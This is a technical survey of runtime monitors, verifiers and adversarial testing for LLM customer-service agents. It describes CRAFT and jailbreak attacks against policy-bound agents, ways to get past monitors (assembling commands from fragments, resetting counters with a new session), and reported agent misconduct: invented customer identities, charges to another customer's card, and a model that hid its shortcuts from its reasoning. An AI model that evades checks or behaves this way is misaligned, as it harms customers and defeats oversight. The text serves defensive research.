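Some mistakes are visible in a model's written reasoning before the agent proposes any action. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that checks this reasoning while the model is still writing. At regular intervals, the system starts a copy of the model from the same point and prompts the copy for the values that the checks need, such as the moves made so far in a maze. Ordinary code then tests those values while the original model keeps writing. If a check fails, the system discards everything written since the copy was made, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system gives no answer.

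Reasoning can be checked in parallel because the text can be discarded, but calls that change something outside the model must wait for the result of the check. Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen* gives the example of a rule that refunds must go to the original payment method. If the agent proposes a different method, the software rejects the call and returns the reason to the model.

Early checks helped on reasoning problems. Bhat and colleagues compared them with a method that applied the same checks only to finished answers, with up to four attempts each. Accuracy on mazes was 97.9% with early checks and 88.8% with the other method. On a set of programming problems, it was 76.5% with early checks and 64.0% with the other method.

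The copy of the model can extract a value wrongly, and a false alarm may then derail sound reasoning. Bhat and colleagues analyse this by treating a run as a series of steps, each compliant or not. Let δ be the chance that a compliant run goes wrong at the next step, and γ the chance that a non-compliant run recovers by itself. Over a long run, the share of compliant steps is

γ / (γ + δ)

With δ = 5% and γ = 10%, this share is 67%. Now suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and its feedback repairs 60% of those it catches. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of compliant steps, and the run stays compliant after 80% of those interruptions. The share then rises to about 91%. If the monitor raised false alarms on half of all compliant steps, and the run stayed compliant after only 30% of them, the share would fall to 59%, which is worse than having no monitor. In the experiments, extraction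 errors affected 0.04% of maze states and none of 14,600 tool calls. Free-form reasoning with less structure than a maze would probably produce more of these errors.

The system's best-known result is on τ²-bench, where it raised the score of Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, from 32.2% to 87.7% on telecom tasks. The checks examined tool calls and their results, not the model's reasoning. Checks generated from the written policy raised the score by only 10 points, to 42.1%. Another 29 points came from checks that the researchers added after studying failed runs. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The last 17 points came from a small model that processed each request and listed the tool calls needed to complete it. Most of the improvement came from knowledge that was not in the policy, some of it specific to this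 benchmark.

Checks on reasoning can also mislead if developers train a model on the results. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

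Interwhen corrects a running model without changing its weights, so the Google result is not direct evidence against Interwhen. The danger would arise if a developer later trained the model to avoid the monitor's corrections. A monitor on tool calls is less exposed to this danger, because a model cannot issue a refund through the refund tool without calling that tool.

### What a monitor guarantees

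For a safety property, the guarantee of a monitor such as ContrAgent or Agent-C has the form

every relevant action passes through the monitor ∧ every predicate is true to the facts → no action that runs permanently violates the contract

The contract can refer only to what the monitor can observe. If the monitor reads only refund calls, the contract can't cover promises made in chat or the agent's reasons for choosing one customer's request over another's.

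Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation. It is hardest to meet for agents that can run code, because one call to Python can do almost anything. Wang and colleagues' checks search the program's source text for things like a command that deletes files. A program that assembles the same command from fragments, or downloads it, could get past them. The condition is easier to meet for a shop that puts the monitor directly in front of the payment service and gives only the monitor the service's password. Whatever code the agent writes, it can then issue a refund only by sending the monitor an explicit refund request that includes the amount.

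The second condition covers the counters and records as well as the labels. Xiao and colleagues assume that the software running the agent reports every event faithfully, and their counters reset with each session. Suppose the shop adds the clause G(number of refunds ≤ 1). A customer who has received a $42 refund can open a new conversation and ask for another, and the monitor's count will be back at zero. To prevent that, the monitor must check the shop's own database for earlier refunds. It must also lock the record until the payment is complete, or two simultaneous conversations could both pass the check before either refund is recorded.

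## Whether agents finish their tasks when unsafe actions are blocked

A monitor can block every forbidden refund, yet customers may still not get the refunds the shop owes them. Counting blocked calls can't show this, because the outcome depends on what the agent does after a block. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) therefore judged separately whether each task ended correctly and whether the agent broke a rule along the way.

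### Three measures of success

For task i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the final state is correct and 0 if not. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule and 0 if it broke none. Over n tasks,

success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ (1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 500 forbidden calls across 100 tasks. The monitor blocks 470 of them, or 94%. The other 30 run, each in a different task.

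| | No violation | At least one violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Not completed | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The agent completed 22% of the tasks unsafely and only 4% safely, for a total success rate of 26%. These rates are compatible with blocking 94% of forbidden calls, because one missed call makes a whole task unsafe. If a monitor catches each forbidden call independently with probability 0.94, a task with ten such calls stays free of violations with probability 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. In 66 of the tasks, the agent broke no rule but didn't finish the job.

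### The Verifier Tax experiment

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B (2025) and GLM-4-9B (2024), on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, running each task three times per configuration. In the baseline, every tool call ran immediately. In Triad, the same model planned the next step, proposed a call and then verified its own proposal. Triad-Safety also put the domain's rules into the verifier's prompt. After a rejection the model could revise its proposal, but after three rejections in one turn the system ran the last proposal anyway, which happened in 28 of 1,980 episodes. The verifier was a language model that could make mistakes, unlike ContrAgent and Agent-C, which are deterministic monitors.

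The table gives the success rate, followed by the safe success rate:

| Model and domain | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

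With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant calls, but at most 0.6% of tasks ended safely and correctly. In 11 of the 12 settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended that way.

The agents' success rate barely changed with verification, although the paper's title suggests that it fell. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to about 5% with one. Dantas and colleagues list the finding in their review as "enforcement reduces" safe success, which these figures don't support. The clearest drawback was the extra computation. The Triad designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the baseline because they plan and verify at every turn.

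Most of the unsafe successes in retail involved invented identifiers. In one task the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent made up a name and a postcode. The lookup tool returned an account, the agent continued, and the benchmark gave it the full score. Sah and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail episodes, although elsewhere they give the same figure as a share of its unsafe successes.

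The verifier was unlikely to catch this because its instructions told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, since searching is how the agent establishes who the customer is. An invented name could therefore pass the verifier but count as a violation in the later audit, which probably explains much of the gap between 94% and 0.6%. The audit's definition may also be too broad. It covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, taken literally, includes an order number the customer typed into the chat.

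Agents seldom finished a task after an action was blocked, mostly because they seldom finished tasks even without a block. Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of tasks with at least one intervention that still succeed, and report rates from 21% down to nearly zero. The zero for GPT-OSS-20B in retail comes from only three cases of one kind of rejection. After the other kind, 17.4% of its retail tasks succeeded under Triad-Safety. Across both models, 21.3% of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of tasks with only a rejection and 7.7% of tasks with both.

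### Why enforcement raised success elsewhere

ContrAgent and Agent-C left success rates roughly unchanged, and Soteria raised safe success on most of its tests. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a larger gain with a simpler method in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They wrote four small programs, called gates, that read an airline's database before the agent changes it. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the gates raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

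The gain came from how the benchmark scores tasks. The airline's tools run any well-formed call, so a forbidden cancellation goes through and leaves the database in the wrong state. Without gates, 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were wrong database states with no error message. A gate blocks the call, so the database stays intact and the agent can still finish correctly. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%; on the other 24, the change was within chance. In the retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, a set of gates brought no gain.

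An agent can invent an identity and still leave the database in the correct final state. This happened in Sah and colleagues' retail example, so blocking the illegitimate action could not have raised the success rate. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments, but that is an inference, because nobody has scored both sets of runs by the same rules.

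*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the share of episodes counted as unsafe depends on the scoring method. Its monitor, which checks calls against 45 rules written in Lean, was tested on τ²-bench with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 episodes, so about 2% of episodes were unsafe by that measure. A language model that judged the same episodes against the full prose policy flagged 9.7%. Sah and colleagues' audit classed nearly every successful GPT-OSS-20B episode as unsafe. Weak models can't be the whole explanation, because even the smallest Qwen model completed 45.3% of its tasks with LeanGuard switched on and explaining its refusals.

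These experiments also do not show that stronger models handle enforcement better. With LeanGuard and explanations, the change in success ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest. Reddy and colleagues' gates helped gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2 by similar amounts.

### What helps an agent after a block

Two experiments kept the rules fixed and varied the message that follows a refusal. LeanGuard returned either a bare notice that the call had not run, or an explanation that named the broken rule and added a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm". Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the denied actions when given explanations, compared with 5.5% when given bare notices. Total success was 70.9% with explanations, 68.9% with bare notices and 72.7% with no monitor. The two-point difference between explanations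 and bare notices could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The recovery figures are much lower than the success rates, but many denied actions should never run in any form. This definition counts an agent as failing to recover if it drops a forbidden cancellation and moves on, even if it completes the task.

In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents eventually completed the customer's task. In their system, a language model describes each proposed call, for example by stating whether its arguments fit the user's request, and fixed rules then allow or deny the call. They reran 70 attack cases in which denials had occurred. After a denial, agents completed 50.0% of tasks if the refusal gave a reason, 32.5% if it was generic and 34.9% if it was silent. The sample is small, but the results agree in direction with LeanGuard's.

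An agent also needs a permitted way to finish. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set tasks that require a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it. They made the first three calls to the protective service fail, but an equivalent permitted route was always available. Without a guard, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from 2026, completed all 36 tasks but kept the protection in only 19. With a guard that only blocked unprotected actions, it completed nearly all of them safely. GPT-4o mini did so in only 9 of 35 tasks under blocking alone, and in 21 of 33 when the guard also guided it to the permitted route. The guidance included both more information and a suggested route, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

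Software could also find a permitted alternative to a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a nearby permitted call after each denial. The search found a provably permitted replacement for 88 of the 252 calls denied because of a wrong argument, usually a refund to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded sessions, so no agent received a suggestion, and the effect on task completion is unknown.

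Checking identifiers is the least tested remedy. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session, but they did not run an agent with this check. LeanGuard checks each order against the authenticated customer's account, and it stopped 268 calls on things the customer did not own. Sankar and colleagues did not test LeanGuard with only this check turned off, so its contribution to safe success is unmeasured.

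Dantas and colleagues suggest that blocking causes agents to invent credentials. But the made-up name in Sah and colleagues' study came from the baseline, which had no verifier to block anything. The review also hypothesises that agents handle refusals badly because refusals may be rare in training data. Each refusal would then put the model in an unfamiliar situation where it errs more often, and its errors could grow with the square of the number of steps. No study has tested this, and success differed only slightly between tasks with and without a rejection, which gives the hypothesis little support.

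### Refusing valid actions or admitting silent failures

Every monitor that relies on imperfect information trades off wrong refusals against missed violations. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but their baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small language model used as the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but only by blocking 78% of all calls. On a set of office tasks where no attack succeeded with or without the gate, the completion rate fell from 26.4% to 16.3% when the gate was used.

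*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures this trade-off for shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system, and for edits to program files. It distinguishes clean failures, in which the action does not run and the agent finds out, from silent failures, in which the action has the wrong effect and no error appears. Its checks use no language model.

For shell commands, the checker tests whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists and whether it accepts the given options. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program-name checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms. All the false alarms came from options that the checker failed to extract from the programs' help pages. Letting one ambiguous class of options through cut false alarms to 7.0%. This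 change could not cause the checker to miss more errors in the test, because none of the artificial errors belonged to that class.

The value of such a checker depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid, the checker catches about 19 and also flags about 69 valid ones, so most of its alarms are false. Althoubi addresses this by blocking commands only when they fail an exact check and treating doubtful options as warnings.

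The success of an edit depends most on how the agent specifies its location. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 replaces the wrong lines if somebody has added a line above them. After a one-line shift, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quote the surrounding code failed cleanly when the match had to be exact. Approximate matching applied 98% of edits correctly in files that had changed, but put 2.3% in the wrong place. Althoubi's stricter method refuses whenever the match is doubtful. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of the edits to changed files. Compared with approximate matching, it refuses roughly 20 more edits for each silent error it avoids, so it is worth using if a corrupted file is worse than 20 repeated attempts.

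These rates are for artificial errors. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, and all were valid. The checks also don't assess whether an action is wise, so a well-formed command that deletes the customer database would pass.

### Evidence from newer models

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the Verifier Tax figures and give the finding their lowest certainty grade. They cite two benchmarks with a similar gap between how often agents complete tasks and how often they complete them safely. On one, the best agent both completed the task and obeyed every safety constraint less than 40% of the time, but that benchmark did not block unsafe actions.

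Large models also complete tasks unsafely. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of model and agent software, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on office tasks that contained planted risks. The agents completed 93.7% of the tasks, and 70.7% of the completed runs were unsafe. Of the unsafe runs, 97.4% still passed their completion test, so checking only for task completion would have missed nearly all of them.

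Results with a guard are mixed. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) covers six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and reports that a guardrail acting during execution repaired 19.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 0.5% of cases. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer's desktop, a guard cut unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%. Safe success stayed at 62.2% because the guard turned one unsafe run into a safe success but halted one run that would have succeeded. It also halted another unsafe run. None of these studies repeats Sah and colleagues' design, with the same tasks and audit, on a leading model of 2026.

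### A separate clause for completion

An agent that never calls a tool fully conforms to any contract made up only of prohibitions. Real defences can come close to this. The LeanGuard paper also reports a test on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in which the agent could read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom domain, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the same restriction had almost no effect on task completion. Ma and colleagues also ran CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from the reading of untrusted data, in their MetaPermit tests. Attacks succeeded in under 0.3% of cases, but the agent completed only 25.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62.8% without a defence. The agent often stopped after one or two tool calls.

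The shop's contract therefore needs a clause that requires the work to be done, for example

G(valid refund request → F(refund ∨ handover to a person))

This clause is a liveness property, so a monitor can't enforce it. An agent could also satisfy it simply by handing every customer to a person. The shop would have to add a target across many sessions, such as completing 90% of valid requests without a violation or a handover. Neither a single trace nor a proof about the monitor can show whether the agent meets that target, so the shop would have to run the agent on representative tasks, with the monitor on and off.

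Those tasks should include requests the agent ought to grant and requests it ought to refuse, with results reported separately for each. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent was supposed to deny a refund and transfer the customer to a person. An agent that did nothing would leave the database in the correct final state, so a benchmark that compares only final states could count it as a success.

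## Adversarial testing against contracts

Adversarial testing searches for a run in which the agent violates a stated clause, whereas representative tasks show how the agent behaves with ordinary customers. The tester chooses what the customer says, what the database contains and what the tools return. After each run, the tester uses an oracle, a procedure that determines whether the agent broke the clause.

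A clause such as "no refund comes before approval" is a claim about every run:

for every run r, r satisfies the clause

One session with an unapproved refund disproves the claim that the agent never issues one. The counterexample stands even if the agent, whose replies vary by chance, handles the same conversation correctly next time. It is valid only if the clause applies to that session, the violation really happened, and the shop wants the clause kept.

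A search that finds no violations supports the claim that an agent meets its contract only to the extent that the search was strong and covered the relevant cases. A solver covers every case its formula describes, but a thousand test conversations can rule out violations only in those conversations. They also don't give a violation rate for real customers, because testers choose difficult conversations on purpose and statistical bounds need a representative sample.

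### From a prompt to a test

An adversarial test needs a clause to aim at, and many companies have only a prompt and a set of tools. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTEST*, start from those two things. Their software, AgenTest, has a language model extract rules from three sources:

- Tool definitions show which argument values a tool accepts, and which calls need the output of an earlier call.
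- The prompt contains explicit instructions. The software tracks which passages the extracted rules quote, and has the model reread any passage that no rule quotes.
- The model's own knowledge of the business suggests rules that nobody wrote down, for example that an agent should not compensate a customer twice for one incident.

The third source easily produces rules about things that don't exist in the agent's environment, such as a passenger's "eligibility to travel" when no database field records it. The model therefore has to name the field, sentence or parameter that defines each concept in an inferred rule, and ordinary code checks that the named item exists.

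AgenTest then splits each rule into scenarios of the form Given–When–Then. "Given" states the facts that must hold, "When" the customer's request, and "Then" what the agent must, may or must not do. Suppose an airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours (C₁), the airline cancelled the flight (C₂), the ticket is business class (C₃) or insurance covers the customer's reason (C₄). The agent must refuse when

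¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄

Making the booking older than 24 hours isn't enough to test whether the agent refuses a forbidden cancellation, since a business class ticket could still be cancelled. AgenTest derives six scenarios from this rule. Four allow the cancellation, one for each condition. The other two forbid it, because the first three conditions are false and the customer has either no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason.

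Next the software makes the "Given" part true. It translates each condition on stored data into a table, a field, an operator and a value, such as (orders, status, =, delivered), and searches the test database for a matching record. If it finds none, it alters a record to match. A second language model plays the customer and is given only the information that customer would have.

Plain requests seldom expose faults, so Quan and colleagues wrote a library of 67 interaction strategies, grouped by the kind of rule they test. For a rule on consent, the customer might agree before the agent has listed the details. For an eligibility rule, the case might narrowly miss a condition. Before each run, AgenTest specifies the expected behaviour and replays a sequence of tool calls that obeys the rule. If that sequence fails, it discards the test so a faulty set-up doesn't count against the agent. In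 later rounds, AgenTest selects strategies more often if they have already exposed violations.

The oracle uses code to check conditions on arguments, database states and the order of calls. It uses a language model to judge conditions on the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change. The model must support its judgements with quotations from the trace, and if code can't find the quotations there, the condition stays undecided.

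### A bag on somebody else's reservation

In the paper's main example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to a reservation that belongs to Bob. The prompt requires the agent to identify the user, and the tool requires a reservation number, but neither requires the user to own the reservation. AgenTest can infer the missing rule from general knowledge of the business. As a specification it could read:

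- Given: the reservation belongs to another customer.
- When: the user asks to add a checked bag.
- Then: the agent must not change the reservation.

The software sets up the test by pairing Bob's existing reservation with a different customer, Alice. The simulated Alice receives her own user number and the reservation number, but none of Bob's private information. In the run, the agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success.

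Code can serve as the oracle here, without a language model, by comparing the owner's number with Alice's. A benchmark that checks only the final database would miss the violation, because the record would be the same if Bob had ordered the bag himself. Quan and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules in the tools, which currently accept requests on anyone's reservation.

### What AgenTest found

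Quan and colleagues tested the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, running each on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. AgenTest produced 551 specifications and could build tests for 504. Of the other 47, 26 were wrong and 21 needed a state that the test environment could not hold. They tested each of the 504 specifications three times per model, once with a plain request and twice with a strategy. Two of the authors then read every trace, and the results include only the violations they confirmed.

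The agents violated 89 specifications on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 on Qwen-3.8-Flash. Three other test methods, including the benchmark's own tasks, together exposed 26 and 49. The strategies made most of the difference, as a comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows:

| Version | Runs | Specifications violated | Share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 504 | 6 | 1.2% |
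| Strategies picked at random | 1,512 | 84 | 6.9% |
| AgenTest | 1,512 | 89 | 7.7% |

AgenTest had three times as many runs, which partly explains the gap between 6 and 89. A fairer comparison is the rate per run, which was 1.2% for plain requests and roughly 11% for the two rounds with strategies. Preferring strategies that had worked before led to only five more violated specifications than choosing at random, and that difference could be luck.

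About 60% of the faulty runs on each model left no sign of the fault in the final state. The database didn't change in 42% of the faulty runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 37% on Qwen-3.8-Flash. In the other runs that left no sign, the agent wrote something that a correct run could also have written, as with Bob's bag.

The most common fault was a tool call with an invalid or unsupported argument, in 43 of the 89 violated specifications and 46 of the 121. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 of the 89 came from rules that neither the prompt nor the tools state. Quan and colleagues treat these as defects of the whole agent, which the developer may have to fix in the prompt or the tools. That seems fairer than blaming the model for breaking a rule nobody gave it. These inferred rules are also the least reliable, as reviewers judged 80.6% of them correct, compared with 91.2% of those from the prompt. If a rule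 is wrong, behaviour that the business would welcome can be counted as a violation.

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgenTest failed to break 415 of the 504 specifications in any of its three runs, but the other test methods broke 20 of those 415. On Qwen-3.8-Flash, they broke 25 of the 383 that AgenTest had not broken. Most of these violations occurred in long conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation. AgenTest tests one specification at a time, so it never created such conversations.

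### Customers who know the policy

AgenTest looks for faults across hundreds of rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on customers who want a specific thing the policy forbids. In its system, CRAFT, one module finds the relevant parts of the policy, two plan what the customer should say and leave out, and a fourth holds the conversation with the agent, which can last 30 turns.

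The tests are built from τ-bench. For the airline tasks, the researchers ran an agent that had no policy and listed the actions it took that were not in the official solution. They then checked by hand which of these actions broke the airline's rules. This gave 20 tasks, each with a known forbidden action. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out that action, so an agent that gets confused and does nothing counts as resisting the attack, even though it has failed the customer.

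With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing both the customer and the agent, the type of attack mattered a great deal:

| Simulated customer | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Generic jailbreak prompt | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| No strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |

The generic jailbreak, a published prompt meant to make a model ignore its restrictions, worked less often than a customer's plain request. A company that had tested only with the jailbreak would have thought its agent twice as safe as it was. CRAFT's success rate fell to 55.0% without the module that analyses the policy, so targeting a specific clause gives a tester an advantage.

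The estimate for several attempts uses the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of runs per task, c the number in which the attack succeeded, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take an attack that succeeds in one run out of four. Its chance of success is 25% in one attempt, 1 − 3/6 = 50% in two and 100% in four.

Of the three defences that Nakash and colleagues tried, the best was repeating the relevant parts of the policy to the agent before each reply. This reduced CRAFT's success on the first attempt, but over four attempts CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks, averaged across five agent models. The four-attempt figure may be closer to what a shop would face, since a refused customer can open a new chat.

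Each of these percentages comes from 80 runs of a 2024 model across 20 tasks, with no monitor checking the tool calls. They also depend on which rule the attacker tries to make the agent break. In the retail domain, where the agent only had to authenticate the customer before sensitive actions, CRAFT succeeded against GPT-4o in 2.5% of attempts. CRAFT's attackers had the full policy but didn't learn from failed conversations, and an attacker who did learn could succeed more often.

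### Faults in tools and memory

A workflow can also break its contract without a dishonest customer. In Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu's *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), the system under test consists of several agents that share a memory and call outside services. The tester may reword a request, delay a service, corrupt a response, shuffle search results or insert a note into the shared memory. The aim is to find the cheapest change δ that causes a violation:

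minimise cost(δ), subject to: the run under δ violates at least one clause

with

cost(δ) = c₁ · (tokens changed) + c₂ · (faults triggered) + c₃ · (size of the changes to responses)

The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ express how intrusive each kind of change is, and a budget limits the weighted total. Suppose each changed token adds 0.1 and each triggered fault adds 2. If one timeout of the shop's policy service makes the agent pay out a refund without approval, that counterexample has a total of 2. A 60-token change to the customer's email with the same result has a total of 6. The timeout is more worrying because timeouts happen by themselves. Finding it shows that the smallest total for any counterexample is at most 2, but a smaller one could still exist unless the search tried every combination of changes with a total below 2.

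Some faults are unavoidable, so Paduraru and colleagues add a containment clause. The system must detect any fault within a set number of steps and respond within a further set number, for example by trying again or calling in a person. The final answer must still satisfy the contract. If the shop's agent hits a timeout during approval, it can notice the timeout and hand the customer over to a person, but it violates the contract if it carries on as though it had received approval.

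Each counterexample is saved with the random seed, tool responses and fault schedule needed to replay it. Developers can replay the counterexample after every change to the prompts, tools or rules. An exact replay also requires the model to give the same output for the same seed, which not every provider guarantees. Paduraru and colleagues describe the method but report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many violations it finds or how quickly.

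### Searching by distance to a violation

The size of the tester's changes doesn't show how close the agent came to breaking the rule, so after a failed attempt the tester has little idea what to try next. Engineers who test cars and aircraft can often measure how close a system came to a violation. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use such a measure to find violations in simulated machines controlled by software.

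The measure replaces true and false with a number, called robustness. It is positive when the run satisfies the formula, negative when the run violates it, and close to zero when the outcome was close. It follows the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| G A (always) | The lowest value of A at any moment |
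| F A (eventually) | The highest value of A at any moment |
| not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |

For the rule that a car must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. In one simulation, the driver pressed the throttle fully and then released it, and the car reached 119.6, giving a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reached 120.2, giving a robustness of about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample. The small positive value in the first run shows that it came close to breaking the rule, and a search can compare values from several runs to decide which inputs to try next.

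Ordinary optimisation programs use only these numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5-mini, propose each new attempt. Its prompt contained the formula, the names of the controls, the ten most recent attempts with their scores, and the moment that decided each score. This method ranked first or joint first against existing tools on 14 of 21 standard test rules. On six rules, the first simulation in all ten runs was a counterexample, found before the model had any scores to use.

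Much of the guidance came from the meaning of the words in the prompt. A smaller model given only numbered controls and scores needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the speed rule, and failed to break it in one of ten runs. When the prompt also included the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake", the model needed an average of 1.4 simulations.

The method failed to break two rules about gears in ten runs per rule, each limited to 100 simulations. A gear is a whole number, so many different attempts get the same score, which gives the search no direction. FReaK, a tool that builds a simplified mathematical model of the car and looks for violations in that model, broke the two rules after 8.7 and 2.4 simulations on average. The thousand failed simulations per rule were therefore no evidence that the rule held. The language model broke two other gear rules after 1.3 and 2.3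 simulations, so a flat score makes a search harder but does not always prevent it from succeeding.

Many rules for agents resemble the gear rules. "No refund comes before approval" is either true or false of a session, so its score might be +1 or −1. In the automaton for the refund rule, the state "Broken" is one action away from "Waiting" whether the agent is about to pay or is only greeting the customer. The limit of $42 does have a distance, 42 − amount, but the "and" between the two parts can hide it:

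robustness = min(1, 42 − amount)

For approved refunds of $30 and $40, the distances to the limit are 12 and 2, yet the combined score is 1 both times and starts to fall only when the refund exceeds $41. Scoring each clause separately solves that problem, but the distance in dollars may still be misleading. An agent that refunds $41 for a $41 order is not obviously closer to paying out $50 than one that refunds $30. No change of wording affects a language model as steadily as more throttle increases a car's speed.

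Testers of agents use weaker substitutes. Paduraru and colleagues add up the severity of the clauses that a step violates, so the score stays at zero until a violation occurs. AgenTest keeps a record of successful strategies. A tester could also repeat each conversation many times and use the share of runs with a violation as a score. That would distinguish a request that causes a violation once in 20 attempts from one that never does, but every comparison would require dozens of runs.

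### A tester with the agent's blind spots

If the same model plays the customer and the agent, it may not generate the requests that it would mishandle. The choice of tester matters. When Nakash and colleagues had five models attack the same GPT-4o agent, success rates ranged from 42.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 70.0% for GPT-4o itself. Models were not consistently worse at attacking themselves. DeepSeek-V3 did worst against itself, but Qwen2.5 did best against itself. However, LLaMA-3.3 planned the attacks for all five models, so the results don't cover any plans that it did not generate.

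AgenTest divides the work among several models. GPT-4.1 extracts the rules, Claude Opus 5.5 writes the tests and judges the conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer. Using a separate judge reduces the risk that a model will grade its own mistakes leniently. But if GPT-4.1 fails to extract a rule, no later stage will add a test for it. The agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested with a customer played by the same model, and it broke fewer rules than the agent on Qwen-3.8-Flash. The two agents' models differ in too many other ways to tell whether sharing a model with the customer made the test easier.

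Testing every rule separately can still miss violations that arise when rules are combined. The 504 testable specifications form 126,756 possible pairs, and the violations that AgenTest missed but the other methods found came mostly from conversations that combined goals. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgenTest and the other three methods had only six violated specifications in common. This small overlap suggests that there are probably more violations that none of the methods found.

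### An oracle that errs

Missed violations are harder to notice than false alarms. A person can discover a false alarm by reading the single trace reported as a counterexample, but a missed violation is recorded as a passed test, and people rarely reread passed tests.

Quan and colleagues manually reviewed all 1,512 of their tool's runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the oracle's verdict matched theirs in 1,476 (97.6%). The oracle raised 195 alarms, of which they confirmed 161. The other 34 were false alarms, so at most two of the 36 disagreements were missed violations. They report these figures for no other model, and they were checking a tool they had built themselves.

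Alarms were more reliable when the agents failed more often. The reviewers confirmed 142 of 157 alarms in runs with a strategy from the library. In runs with plain requests they confirmed 19 of 38, so half of those alarms were false. A shop with a well-behaved agent should expect a rate closer to the second, and should have a person check each alarm before anyone changes the agent.

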